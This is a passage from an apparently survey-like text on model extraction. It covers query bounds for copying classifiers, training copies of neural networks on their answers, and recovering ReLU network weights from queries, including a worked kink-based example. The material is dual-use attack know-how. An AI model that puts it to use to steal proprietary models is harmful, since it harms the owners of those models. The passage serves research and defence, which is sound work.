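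The number of answers depends on how flexible the family of rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can accept or reject any single applicant but can't accept the lower-rated of two applicants and reject the higher-rated one. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can split three points in all eight ways if they form a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, or d if their boundary must pass through the origin.

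When the inputs are drawn at random, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) proves that the number of answers needed in the worst case is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension. Choosing any copy that fits all the answers takes at most about log(1/ε) times as many. Hanneke's method avoids this extra factor by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and letting them vote. But a vote of several linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier, so an outsider who wants a copy of the same kind as the original may prefer to fit a single classifier and accept the extra factor.

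The 1/ε arises for the same reason as in the lender's case. If two rules agree on 99% of inputs, the outsider can't tell them apart until a random input falls in the remaining 1%. The chance that n random inputs all miss that 1% is 0.99^n, which first drops below 1% at n = 459.

For chosen queries, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, proved that an outsider can copy any linear classifier, under any distribution, with a number of queries of order d·log(1/ε), times some factors that grow slowly with d. Their outsider works in two stages:

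1. Collect enough random inputs, without labels, that any linear classifier that labels them all correctly must have a disagreement rate below ε.
2. Find all their labels with far fewer queries than there are inputs.

The second stage is possible because an outsider who knows the weights roughly can predict the label of any input far from the boundary. Inputs close to the boundary are harder to predict, so Hopkins and colleagues stretch and rotate the data, which changes no labels, until many of the inputs are far from it. They predict the labels of those inputs and repeat the procedure on the rest.

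For a family with d = 10, the two rates look like this, with logarithms to base 2:

| Disagreement rate ε | Random decisions, d/ε | Chosen queries, d·log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 33 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The table leaves out constant factors, so its entries show how the counts grow and are not forecasts. Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of random decisions by ten and adds about 33 chosen queries. For the threshold lender, where d is 1 and ε is 0.005, the formulas give 200 random decisions and 7.6 chosen queries, close to the 300 and seven worked out above. The match may be less close for other families.

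### One bit per answer

No way of choosing queries can improve on the right-hand column by more than a constant factor. Each answer is either "accept" or "reject", so there are at most 2^m possible sequences of m answers. The outsider's copy depends only on the answers, so a given method can produce at most 2^m different copies. (Random choices by the outsider don't change the argument much.) These copies must include one within ε of every rule the owner might be using.

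For thresholds with ε = 0.005, each copy covers a stretch of length 0.01, so the outsider needs at least 100 copies to cover the range from 0 to 1. Six answers allow only 64 copies, so guaranteeing this accuracy takes at least seven answers, and bisection does it in seven.

Describing a linear classifier with d weights to within ε takes about d·log(1/ε) bits, so learning it takes at least about that many yes-or-no answers (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*). The experiment on handwritten digits from the last section came close to this limit. Its hidden classifier had 64 weights and a boundary through the origin, so scaling the weight vector to length 1 leaves 63 free numbers. Finding its direction to within 0.0001 takes roughly 63 × log₂(10,000), or about 840 bits, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries.

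The limit doesn't apply to scores because one score can carry many bits. A probability with five decimal places has about 100,000 possible values, so it can carry up to 17 bits. This is why an outsider with scores could recover d weights and a constant from only d + 1 answers.

### From angles to disagreement rates

For linear classifiers through the origin, an angle like the one in the digits experiment converts exactly into a disagreement rate when the inputs are rotationally symmetric, meaning equally common in every direction.

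Let α be the angle between the true weight vector w and the copy's weight vector ŵ. Take the flat plane that contains both vectors. Only an input's position within this plane affects the two labels, because the rest of the input is at right angles to both vectors and adds nothing to either total. Within the plane, the two decision boundaries are lines that cross at the origin at angle α. The rules disagree in two opposite wedges between these lines, each of angle α. Since inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the wedges contain a share 2α/360 of them, with α in degrees:

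ε = α/180, or α/π with α in radians.

A disagreement rate of 1% therefore corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. If the true weights are (2, −1) and the copy's are (2, −1.1), the angle is about 2.2 degrees and the rules disagree on 1.2% of inputs. By the same conversion, the 0.006-degree tilt in the digits experiment corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 0.003%, and the 39-degree tilt that the Lowd–Meek attack left corresponds to about 22%.

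In the lecture notes *Privacy*, Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026) compare training with copying for a classifier defined by a line through the origin. If inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the line is another threshold, on an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. The expected disagreement after seeing decisions on n random inputs is again about 1/(2n), while an outsider who bisects the angle can guarantee disagreement below 0.8% with seven queries.

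The conversion doesn't hold when inputs lie in some directions more often than in others. Suppose both features follow bell curves, but the first varies ten times as much as the second. A tilt of 1.8 degrees gives a disagreement rate of 9.7% if the true boundary runs along the axis of the first feature, where most of the inputs are, and only 0.1% if it runs along the other axis. The pixels of handwritten digits are not rotationally symmetric either, partly because they are never negative, so the 0.003% and 22% are only rough guides.

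### When choosing queries saves little

Bisection works because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose instead that the lender rejects only the people in one band of width 0.01, and that the outsider knows this but not where the band is. An "accept" at 0.5 shows that the band isn't there, but not whether it lies above or below. If the band is one of 100 equal slices of the range, the outsider may need 99 queries to find it. Choosing the queries hardly helps, since random applicants would hit the band after 100 decisions on average. After the first rejection, the outsider can find any remaining detail by bisection.

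Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) showed that the number of labels needed to reach error ε can grow like log(1/ε) or like 1/ε, depending on which classifier in a family is hidden. The outsider generally can't know in advance which case applies.

The amount of freedom in choosing also matters. An outsider might have a pool of real inputs, such as a collection of emails, and be able to submit any of them but not invent new ones. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare this outsider with the other two in the worst case over all distributions:

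| Family | Random decisions | Choice from a pool | Any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Straight lines, two features | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Intervals | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

An interval accepts everyone between two ratings, so it is the reverse of the band lender. For a line, suppose that all the real inputs lie on a circle. The line can cut off any short arc and leave the rest of the circle on the other side, so an outsider with only real inputs faces the same search as with the band. An outsider who can invent inputs would instead test points far outside the circle in every direction. A line that clips the edge of the circle splits these distant points nearly in half, so a few queries find both labels and bisection can begin.

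Hanneke and Yang showed in 2015 that when outsiders choose inputs from a pool, the number of answers needed grows as log(1/ε) exactly when the family's star number is finite. The star number is the largest number of inputs whose labels the family can change one at a time, starting from some fixed rule. It is at most two for thresholds, where only the labels of the applicants just above and just below the threshold can change this way. It is infinite for intervals, because a tiny interval can pick out any one applicant. Wang and Dughmi show that when outsiders can invent inputs, the star number no longer determines which families achieve log(1/ε). Neither does a natural extension of the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled examples needed to single out a rule. They conjecture that a different number, which they call the synthesized halving dimension, does.

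The worst case over all input distributions might be too pessimistic, so other theorists fix the distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues study linear classifiers whose boundary can be anywhere and whose inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. Let p be the share of inputs with the rarer label. If a lender rejects one applicant in a thousand, the outsider needs about 1,000 queries to see a rejection. The outsider can avoid this only by accepting an error ε above p, and then a copy that accepts everyone is good enough.

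With a pool, the outsider needs even more answers, about d/p. Random inputs with many features are almost at right angles to one another, so finding one rejected input helps little in finding the next. The outsider needs about d rejected inputs before their average points towards the true weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that choosing inputs from a pool can't do much better than getting decisions on random inputs, unless the pool's size grows exponentially with a power of d.

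An outsider who can invent inputs needs the 1/p queries only once, and then about d times a power of log(1/ε) more. Testing distant points could avoid even the 1/p queries, but Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a tiny amount of noise in the answers defeats this method. A lender might also refuse an application that lists an income of a trillion dollars. It is easier to start with some rejections from existing records, which removes the 1/p term from their bound.

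Linear classifiers through the origin are easier to learn because they split symmetric inputs evenly, so neither label is rare. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves that learning these classifiers from a pool takes about as few labels as learning them from invented inputs, provided two conditions hold. The inputs, or their mirror images through the origin, must cover every direction, and no flat surface through the origin may contain a positive share of the inputs. If either condition fails, the number of labels rises back to 1/ε for some distributions. Even when both hold, the pool that Sharma's method searches grows exponentially with the number of features, so saving labels requires collecting a huge number of inputs.

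### Assuming the wrong kind of model

These rates all assume that the hidden classifier belongs to the family from which the outsider picks the copy. Suppose the lender accepts ratings from 0.6 to 0.95 and rejects higher ones, perhaps because those customers rarely pay interest. If the outsider still assumes a single threshold, the best choice is 0.6, which disagrees with the lender on 5% of applicants however many answers the outsider collects.

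Choosing queries can make the mistake harder to notice. The seven bisection queries go to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and then four points between 0.56 and 0.61, and every answer fits a threshold. The outsider's copy accepts from 0.598 and is supposedly guaranteed to disagree with the lender on at most 0.4% of applicants, but it actually disagrees on 5.2%. Random decisions would have revealed the problem as soon as they included an applicant rated above 0.95. An outsider can get the benefit of both methods by checking the finished copy on random inputs. If the copy disagrees with the lender on 5% of applicants, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

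A wrong family also changes how quickly the outsider approaches the best available copy. When the family is right, one contradictory answer eliminates a candidate, but when it is wrong, every candidate eventually contradicts some answer, so the outsider has to compare how many mistakes each one makes. Suppose that one candidate accepts everyone in a group of applicants, another rejects them all, and the two agree on everyone else. If the lender accepts 51% of the group in a pattern too intricate for either candidate to match, finding out which one makes fewer mistakes takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, answers from that group.

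The usual worst-case rate is therefore d/ε², where ε is now the disagreement beyond that of the best rule in the family. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, this gives 100,000 answers instead of 1,000. The rate comes from a setting where the same input can get different labels, as when two doctors disagree about a scan. A hidden classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time, so fewer answers might be enough.

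*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. Consistent labels help if any two rules in the family differ on at most K inputs. The outsider can then memorise the answers it has seen and use the best-fitting rule for the rest, and the number of random decisions it needs grows like K^(1/3)/ε for a fixed VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. But two different thresholds differ on infinitely many ratings, and two linear classifiers with different boundaries differ on infinitely many inputs. Memorising then doesn't help, because almost every new applicant has a rating the outsider has never seen. For families like these, Ben-David and Urner proved in 2014 that the number of decisions needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

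Chosen queries improve on this for linear copies, but with a weaker accuracy guarantee. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues makes no assumption about the hidden classifier, and the number of queries grows only with 1/p and with d times a power of log(1/ε). The algorithm guarantees a disagreement rate of at most a constant multiple of the best linear rule's, plus ε. If the best linear rule disagrees on 5% of inputs and the multiple is 3, the guarantee is 15% plus ε. Matching the best linear rule's rate is computationally hard if the copy has to be linear.

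The outsider can also choose a larger family in the hope that it contains the hidden classifier. This raises d and the number of answers needed, which is consistent with the extra queries Tramèr and colleagues used when they copied a simple model with a large neural network.

### How deployed classifiers differ

A commercial classifier rarely satisfies the assumptions behind these rates. Owners usually don't disclose the classifier's family, and a lender may well combine a statistical model with hand-written rules, like the cut-off at 0.95, that don't fit any standard family. An outsider who can't submit arbitrary inputs, such as a real loan applicant, can't achieve the rates for invented queries. Most owners retrain their models from time to time, so answers collected over a year may come from several different classifiers. Some owners also add random errors to their answers.

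The theorems also require some knowledge of the inputs on which the copy will be used. Wang and Dughmi note that without it, the real inputs could all lie in places the outsider never tested. A rival with its own customers has examples of the real inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assumed an outsider without any, which is one reason they measured angles instead of disagreement rates.

A worst-case rate can greatly overstate how many queries a particular classifier takes. Khouna and colleagues, for example, recovered their random forests with far fewer queries than the worst case. A rate can also understate the practical difficulty, because most of these theorems count answers and ignore computing time. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues remark that someone could design a deep neural network that no efficient outsider could copy, however it chose its queries.

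For ordinary neural networks, choosing which examples to label has helped only modestly. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that, when labels are few, it improved results by only 1–4% over picking examples at random. Making more examples by altering the labelled ones, or also learning from unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%, and choosing still helped a little when combined with these methods. These experiments used true labels rather than a classifier's answers, and they started from few labels, whereas the logarithmic rates matter most when the copy is already good and the outsider wants a much better one. Still, an outsider who plans to copy a neural network from a small number of answers shouldn't expect a saving like the one in the table for d = 10.

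## How closely can a neural network be copied by training on its answers?

An outsider can recover a linear classifier by solving equations and a decision tree by mapping its leaves. Neural networks often have millions of weights in many layers, so outsiders usually use a cruder method: they collect the hidden network's answers to many inputs and train their own network on them. This works on almost any classifier and requires little knowledge of its structure, but it doesn't guarantee an exact copy, whereas solving for the weights directly sometimes can.

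### The training loop

The procedure for copying a neural network is the adaptive retraining that Tramèr and colleagues used on linear classifiers. To copy a service that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships, the outsider submits some unlabelled photographs and trains a copy on the answers. The outsider then looks for photographs on which the copy is nearly evenly split between classes, such as one it gives a 51% chance of being a cat and a 49% chance of being a dog, submits those and retrains the copy.

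In 2017 Papernot and colleagues applied the loop to deeper image classifiers, calling their copies substitute models. In each round, the outsider slightly alters the old photographs to move the copy's answer towards another class, instead of finding new ones, and then asks the hidden network to label the altered versions. Researchers still use this method as a baseline, for example in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), which tracks the copy's fidelity after each round.

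Choosing inputs carefully brings only modest gains when copying a network, as Werner and colleagues also found for networks trained on true labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers under different conditions. With computer-generated images as queries, choosing those for which the copy's prediction was uncertain raised fidelity by 3 to 5 percentage points at 10,000 queries. At 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the effect ranged from −2 to +3 points. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a copy trained on so few answers can't yet be used to identify useful inputs. Altering images with Papernot's method changed fidelity by −4 to +3 points.

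### Natural, unrelated and generated inputs

The kind of data the outsider submits matters much more. The owner's training data works best, followed by other data of the same kind, but an outsider may have neither.

A copier can also submit unrelated photographs. A classifier of bird species must assign a species even to a photograph of a guitar, and its answer shows how it responds to certain shapes and colours. Correia-Silva and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. According to a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, a copy trained on 3.4 million unrelated images reached 94.0% accuracy, against 95.3% for the original. A copy trained on only 269,000 relevant images reached 90.0%.

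Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, made this approach more selective. The outsider uses images from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million varied photographs, and a second program learns which types of photograph improve the copy most. The team used this method to copy classifiers of birds, indoor scenes and everyday objects.

Data-free extraction, which Truong and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no photographs. The outsider trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images on which the copy and the hidden network give different answers. The outsider then trains the copy on the hidden network's answers to these images, and repeats the two steps. The early images look like noise, so each answer gives little useful information, and the method needed about 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. In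 the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, generator-based attacks that received scores and used at least 20 million queries reached 88% to 94% accuracy. Those that received only labels and used at least 8 million queries reached 74% to 88%.

It is difficult to compare these methods from their published results because each study used different networks and budgets. Oliynyk and colleagues avoided this problem by testing three sources of images on the same hidden network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 97.14% accuracy that returned only labels. The similar photographs came from CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes, and the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The copies reached the following fidelity on real test photographs:

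| Images submitted | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's training images | 82.68% | 88.94% | 92.31% | 95.44% |
| Similar photographs | 73.41% | 84.06% | 86.38% | 91.76% |
| Generated images | 67.10% | 72.14% | 70.63% | 74.00% |

Training on 1,000 of the owner's own images gave a closer copy than training on 45,000 generated ones. The outsider might not notice the difference, because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The last copy in the table had 97.50% fidelity when tested on other generated images. For the copy trained on 45,000 similar photographs, testing on photographs from the same source underestimated fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test images. Its fidelity was 83.48% on those photographs, which are harder to classify, and 91.76% on the test images.

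### Copying a network trained on a billion images

In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on one of the best image classifiers of the time. It had 193 million weights, and its owner had trained it on a billion Instagram images that outsiders couldn't obtain. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its first answer was correct 84.2% of the time, and its five most likely answers included the correct class 97.2% of the time (its top-5 accuracy).

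The outsider had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and submitted either a tenth of them or all of them. The hidden network returned labels and scores. For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ImageNet's public labels, without any queries. They also tried adding a second task that needs no answers from the hidden network. In this task, the copy has to tell whether someone has turned a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which lets it learn from the photographs that the outsider didn't submit. These are the results for the larger of their two kinds of copy:

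| Labels used for training | Photographs labelled | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels, no queries | 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| Hidden network's answers | 130,000 | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| Hidden network's answers, plus rotation task | 130,000 | 86.17% | 88.16% |
| Public labels, no queries | 1.3 million | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| Hidden network's answers | 1.3 million | 94.26% | 96.24% |

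The copy reached a top-5 fidelity of 96.24%, but a network that had never seen the hidden network's answers reached 95.11%, so the 1.3 million answers added only about one point. Two good classifiers agree on most photographs because both are usually right. These figures are not comparable with the label agreement reported elsewhere, because a top-5 measure is much easier to satisfy. When the hidden network returned only its five highest scores, the copy was almost as good as when it returned all 1,000.

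Jagielski and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of queries on two smaller tasks, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used a technique called MixMatch, in which the copy guesses labels for the photographs that the outsider hasn't submitted and trains on these guesses as well. The copies had the following fidelity:

| Task and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
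|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, answers only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |
| House numbers, answers only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| House numbers, MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. Few rivals would have the owner's training photographs, but the outsider in this experiment had all of them (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 73,000 for the house numbers) and lacked only the labels.

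### Two copies trained on the same answers disagree

Training a neural network involves chance. The weights start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and even the graphics processors can give slightly different results from one run to the next. This is why, when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of the clothing classifier on the same answers, the copies reached only 93.4% agreement on ordinary test pictures. The classifier itself was about 90% accurate.

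When the researchers fixed the starting weights and the order of the examples, leaving only the processor's variations, agreement rose to only 93.7%, and to 65.7% on random noise. A real outsider would probably do worse, because the outsider in this experiment knew everything about how the owner had trained the network.

Fidelity is limited because the hidden network's answers don't determine how a copy should label every picture. Suppose two training runs on the same answers produce one copy that labels a certain picture a shirt and another that labels it a coat. At most one of them matches the original on that picture. If two copies disagree on 6.6% of pictures, their disagreement rates with the original must therefore add up to at least 6.6%, so their average fidelity can't exceed 96.7%. The realistic figure is lower, about 93.4% if the owner used the same training procedure, because the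 original is then in effect one more run, and a copy will agree with it about as often as two copies agree with each other.

An outsider who trains many copies and takes their majority vote could exceed the limit of about 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues give for learning-based methods in this setting. If 70% of training runs label a picture a shirt and 30% label it a coat, a single copy matches the original with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The majority vote of many copies is "shirt", which matches the original 70% of the time. Voting can't remove the remaining 30% of disagreement. The limit also depends on the task. The same researchers reached 97.61% on house numbers, where the original made fewer mistakes.

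Copies disagree with the hidden network mostly on inputs that it gets wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies of their best CIFAR-10 classifier matched 98.18% of its correct answers but only 51.40% of its wrong ones. For another classifier with the same design but different training, copies matched 98.44% and 21.13%. Any well-trained network will tend to find the patterns behind the correct answers, whereas many mistakes depend on accidents of training. Fidelity therefore tends not to exceed the hidden network's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that this accuracy is an upper limit, but one of their own copies had 91.95% fidelity to a network with 91.76% accuracy.

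High overall fidelity can mislead an auditor here, as it can with the lender's hidden rule about one district. The best classifier that Oliynyk and colleagues copied was wrong on only 2.86% of the test photographs, so failing to reproduce half of its mistakes lowered the copy's fidelity by about 1.4 points.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examined how much a copy can vary while still closely matching the original. They copied a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, then made thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. The variants kept a fidelity of about 96%, and none differed from the copy on more than 4.4% of the X-rays. But they differed on different X-rays, so between 30% and 74% of the X-rays received a different label from at least one variant, depending on the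 attack and on how many units were off. An X-ray counted even if only one variant in 5,000 disagreed with the copy, so these percentages don't mean that half of the copy's labels were arbitrary. Still, a fidelity of 96% is little help in judging whether the copy is right about a particular patient.

### Deep random networks

There is also a theoretical reason to expect copying to be difficult. Jagielski and colleagues apply to copying a result that Das and colleagues proved about deep networks with random weights and learners that use only averages over many examples. Such a learner might request the share of inputs on which the label is "accept" and the first feature is positive, and receive a slightly inexact value. Theorists call these requests statistical queries, which are different from the queries to the classifier discussed so far. Ordinary neural network training belongs to this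 family because it adjusts the weights according to an average over a batch of examples.

For a random network, these averages become less informative with each added layer, until almost every candidate network would produce the same averages. The number of examples needed for a faithful copy therefore grows exponentially with depth. If each extra layer doubled the number, ten more layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

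The theorem rules out a general guarantee that training on answers will produce a faithful copy of any deep network with reasonable resources. It doesn't show that the networks people use are that hard to copy. Owners train their networks on real data, which gives them much more regular behaviour than random weights do, and the experiments above reached high fidelity on ordinary photographs. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine individual answers closely, such as the attacks that recover weights.

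### Do the answers help an outsider who already has good data?

If the best copies require data like the owner's, an outsider with such data might not need the hidden network. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues used this reasoning in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) to argue that people often exaggerate the practical threat of copying.

One study gave an outsider part of the owner's training data and measured the accuracy of the resulting copy. On CIFAR-10, where the original was 95.54% accurate, a copy trained on a tenth of the data reached 79.21% and one trained on half of it reached 92.09%. On a language task, judging how two sentences relate to each other, the original scored 83.64% and the copies scored 77.85% and 81.94%. The study then trained copies on three kinds of label for the same data: the hidden network's scores, its bare labels, and the true labels supplied by people. All three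 gave nearly the same accuracy and needed about the same amount of training, so the outsider could have paid people to label the data instead of using the hidden network.

Adding unrelated queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an outsider who held 1% of the owner's CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% for one who held half of it. Shafran and colleagues also changed the hidden network so that it gave plausible but false answers to inputs unlike its training data. The benefit of unrelated queries then mostly disappeared, and some copies became worse than copies trained on the suitable data alone. This change had less effect for text, because the unrelated sentences resembled the real ones.

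They also compared the cost of copying a classifier with the cost of labelling the training data. At 2024 prices, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would cost about $2,000 with Google's service or $2,400 with Amazon's. To stay below $2,400, an outsider making 20 million data-free queries would have to pay less than $0.00012 for each. Google's 2016 minimum price was about four times that, which would bring the total to $10,000. An outsider who needed only 3,000 queries could pay up to $0.80 for each.

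This argument concerns only accuracy. An auditor can't learn about the hidden network's mistakes from true labels, so she has to query the network however much data she holds. The hidden network's labels can also be better than the available alternatives. In the 2019 experiment with the billion-image network, copies trained on its answers were more accurate than networks trained on ImageNet's public labels, though only by about half a point when the outsider used all the photographs. Shafran and colleagues themselves accept that labels for medical data may be too expensive to buy elsewhere.

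The most important change since 2023 is that an outsider can now get much of the necessary knowledge free from public models. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.55% fidelity on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 generated images, whereas earlier data-free attacks had used millions. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 5,000 label-only queries with a similar kind of generator, while an older data-free method reached 12.57% with the same number of queries. These results support the claim that suitable knowledge matters more than clever queries, but weaken the conclusion that an outsider must spend about as much as the owner did.

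### The highest fidelity since 2025

An outsider can also build the copy from a public model. Many owners now start from a large network that someone else has trained on millions of images, and train only its final layer for their own task. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied an outsider who starts from the same public network. This outsider can compute the same features as the owner, so there is much less to learn, only the linear classifier in the final layer.

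A copy trained only on a CIFAR-10 classifier's labels for 5,000 random ImageNet photographs agreed with it on 94.28% of test photographs when the classifier was built on a newer, larger public network. Agreement was only 73.20% when the original was a less accurate classifier built on an older, smaller network. The same method did much worse on harder tasks, reaching 60.52% for 67 types of indoor scene and 62.94% for 256 types of object, where 5,000 queries amount to only about 75 and 20 per class. Starting both the original and the copy from CLIP, a public model trained on images with their captions, raised these figures to about 70% and 71%.

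The strongest results against image and text classifiers are as follows:

| Study | Hidden classifier | Queries | Returned | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 45,000 of the owner's training images | Labels | 96.84% |
| Raj and Varma (2025) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 unrelated photographs | Labels | 94.28% |
| Baltz and colleagues (2026) | Chest X-rays | A fifth of the dataset | Scores | About 96% |
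| Baltz and colleagues (2026) | Sentiment of financial news | A fifth of the dataset | Scores | 93.1–94.5% |

The text classifier was a version of BERT, a public language model, and the copy also started from BERT. Baltz and colleagues don't state the number of queries. None of the three studies says what its queries cost, but at Google's 2016 minimum price the 45,000 queries would cost $22.50 and the 5,000 would cost $2.50. The outsider's main expenses are suitable data and, for the larger copies, computing time.

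The table doesn't show which method is best, because the methods were tested under different conditions. The 96.84% came from an outsider who had the owner's images and used the same network design, while the 94.28% came from one who had neither those images nor similar ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a classifier's decisions, avoids ranking copying methods across papers for this reason. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing methods at the same fidelity.

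People also copy language models by training on their answers, which is called distillation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a threat from outsiders who collect answers through many accounts, and treats the work on classifiers as its technical basis. But the percentages in this section don't apply to language models, because two good answers to the same question can use entirely different words, so there is no single label to compare between the copy and the original.

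## Can a neural network's weights be recovered from its answers alone?

Copies trained on a network's answers tend to disagree with it on inputs the network gets wrong. An outsider who wants to match the network everywhere can instead try to calculate its weights, as with the linear classifiers above. This works for small networks of one common type, even from labels alone, but can take billions of queries.

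Cryptographers have done much of the work on recovering a network's weights from its answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared a neural network to a block cipher, which encrypts a message in repeated rounds. Each round of the cipher, like each layer of the network, combines a secret linear step with a public non-linear one, and the network's weights correspond to the cipher's key. Cryptographers test a cipher by encrypting messages they choose and looking for traces of the key in the results. Cipher designers expect this attack, but network designers aim for accuracy and usually don't consider it.

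### A function made of flat pieces

The networks in these attacks are made of simple units called ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Like a linear classifier, each neuron computes a weighted total of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs max(0, total), which is the total if positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on when the total is positive and off otherwise.

Take a network with two features and one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the inputs and the output. The layer has two neurons, A and B:

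f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2).

If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises from 0, both neurons are off at first, so f stays at 0. Neuron A turns on at x₁ = 0.5, and f then rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. Neuron B turns on at x₁ = 2, and f then rises by 8 per unit. The graph has three straight pieces joined at two kinks. With many features, f is linear within each region of inputs, and the kinks lie on the surfaces between regions, where one neuron's total is zero.

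### From a kink to a neuron's weights

Suppose an outsider receives the exact value of f for any input. With x₂ = 0, queries at x₁ = 0 and 0.1 both return 0, while queries at 1 and 1.1 return 3 and 3.6, which lie on the line 6x₁ − 3. This line meets the flat line through the first two points at x₁ = 0.5. A query there returns 0, as it should if f has only one kink between the two pairs of queries.

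The outsider then moves a step of 0.1 from the kink in opposite directions and adds the two answers. Because f is 0 at the kink, this sum measures how sharply the slope changes there:

| Feature changed | Answer after adding 0.1 | Answer after subtracting 0.1 | Sum divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Both together | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron B is off at all these points, so it contributes nothing. The change in slope for x₁ is twice the change for x₂, so A's weight on x₁ is twice its weight on x₂ in magnitude. If the two weights had the same sign, changing both features together would have changed the slope by 6 + 3 = 9. The change was 3, so the signs are opposite and A's weights are proportional to (1, −0.5). A's total is zero at (0.5, 0), so its constant is −0.5.

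The outsider still doesn't know which side of the kink A is on. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) have the same kink at z = 0 and differ only by the straight line z, which other neurons could supply. The weights might therefore be (−1, 0.5) with a constant of 0.5.

In a network this small, the outsider can test every combination of signs. If A were on at (0, 0), f would slope there, but queries show that f is flat. The same test works for B. But the number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶. For most networks, the 2020 attack needed to search through the combinations in this way.

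Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a faster method, the "neuron wiggle", at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024. The outsider starts at one of the neuron's kinks, nudges the input so that the neuron's total rises slightly, and then nudges it the other way. The neuron passes the change on to the network's output only on the side where it is on, and outputs zero on the other. That is probably the side where the network's output changes more. The nudge also affects other neurons, which can cancel the effect, so the outsider repeats the test at many kinks and takes a majority vote.

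### Removing a layer

An outsider who knows the first layer can calculate its outputs for any input. The outsider can then treat the second layer as a first layer that takes those outputs as its inputs, look for its kinks and repeat the procedure. The final layer has no switching neurons, so the outsider can find its weights by solving linear equations.

The outsider also has to work out which layer each kink belongs to. A first-layer neuron gives the same weight ratios at all its kinks, while a second-layer neuron's ratios vary with which first-layer neurons are on.

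Deeper layers are harder to measure because the outsider can't set their inputs freely. First-layer outputs are never negative, and a neuron that is off outputs zero. If a first-layer neuron is off at some kink of a second-layer neuron, that kink gives no information about the weight between the two neurons. The outsider has to combine several kinks to recover all of a deep neuron's weights, because each kink reveals only some of them.

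### Changes that no query can detect

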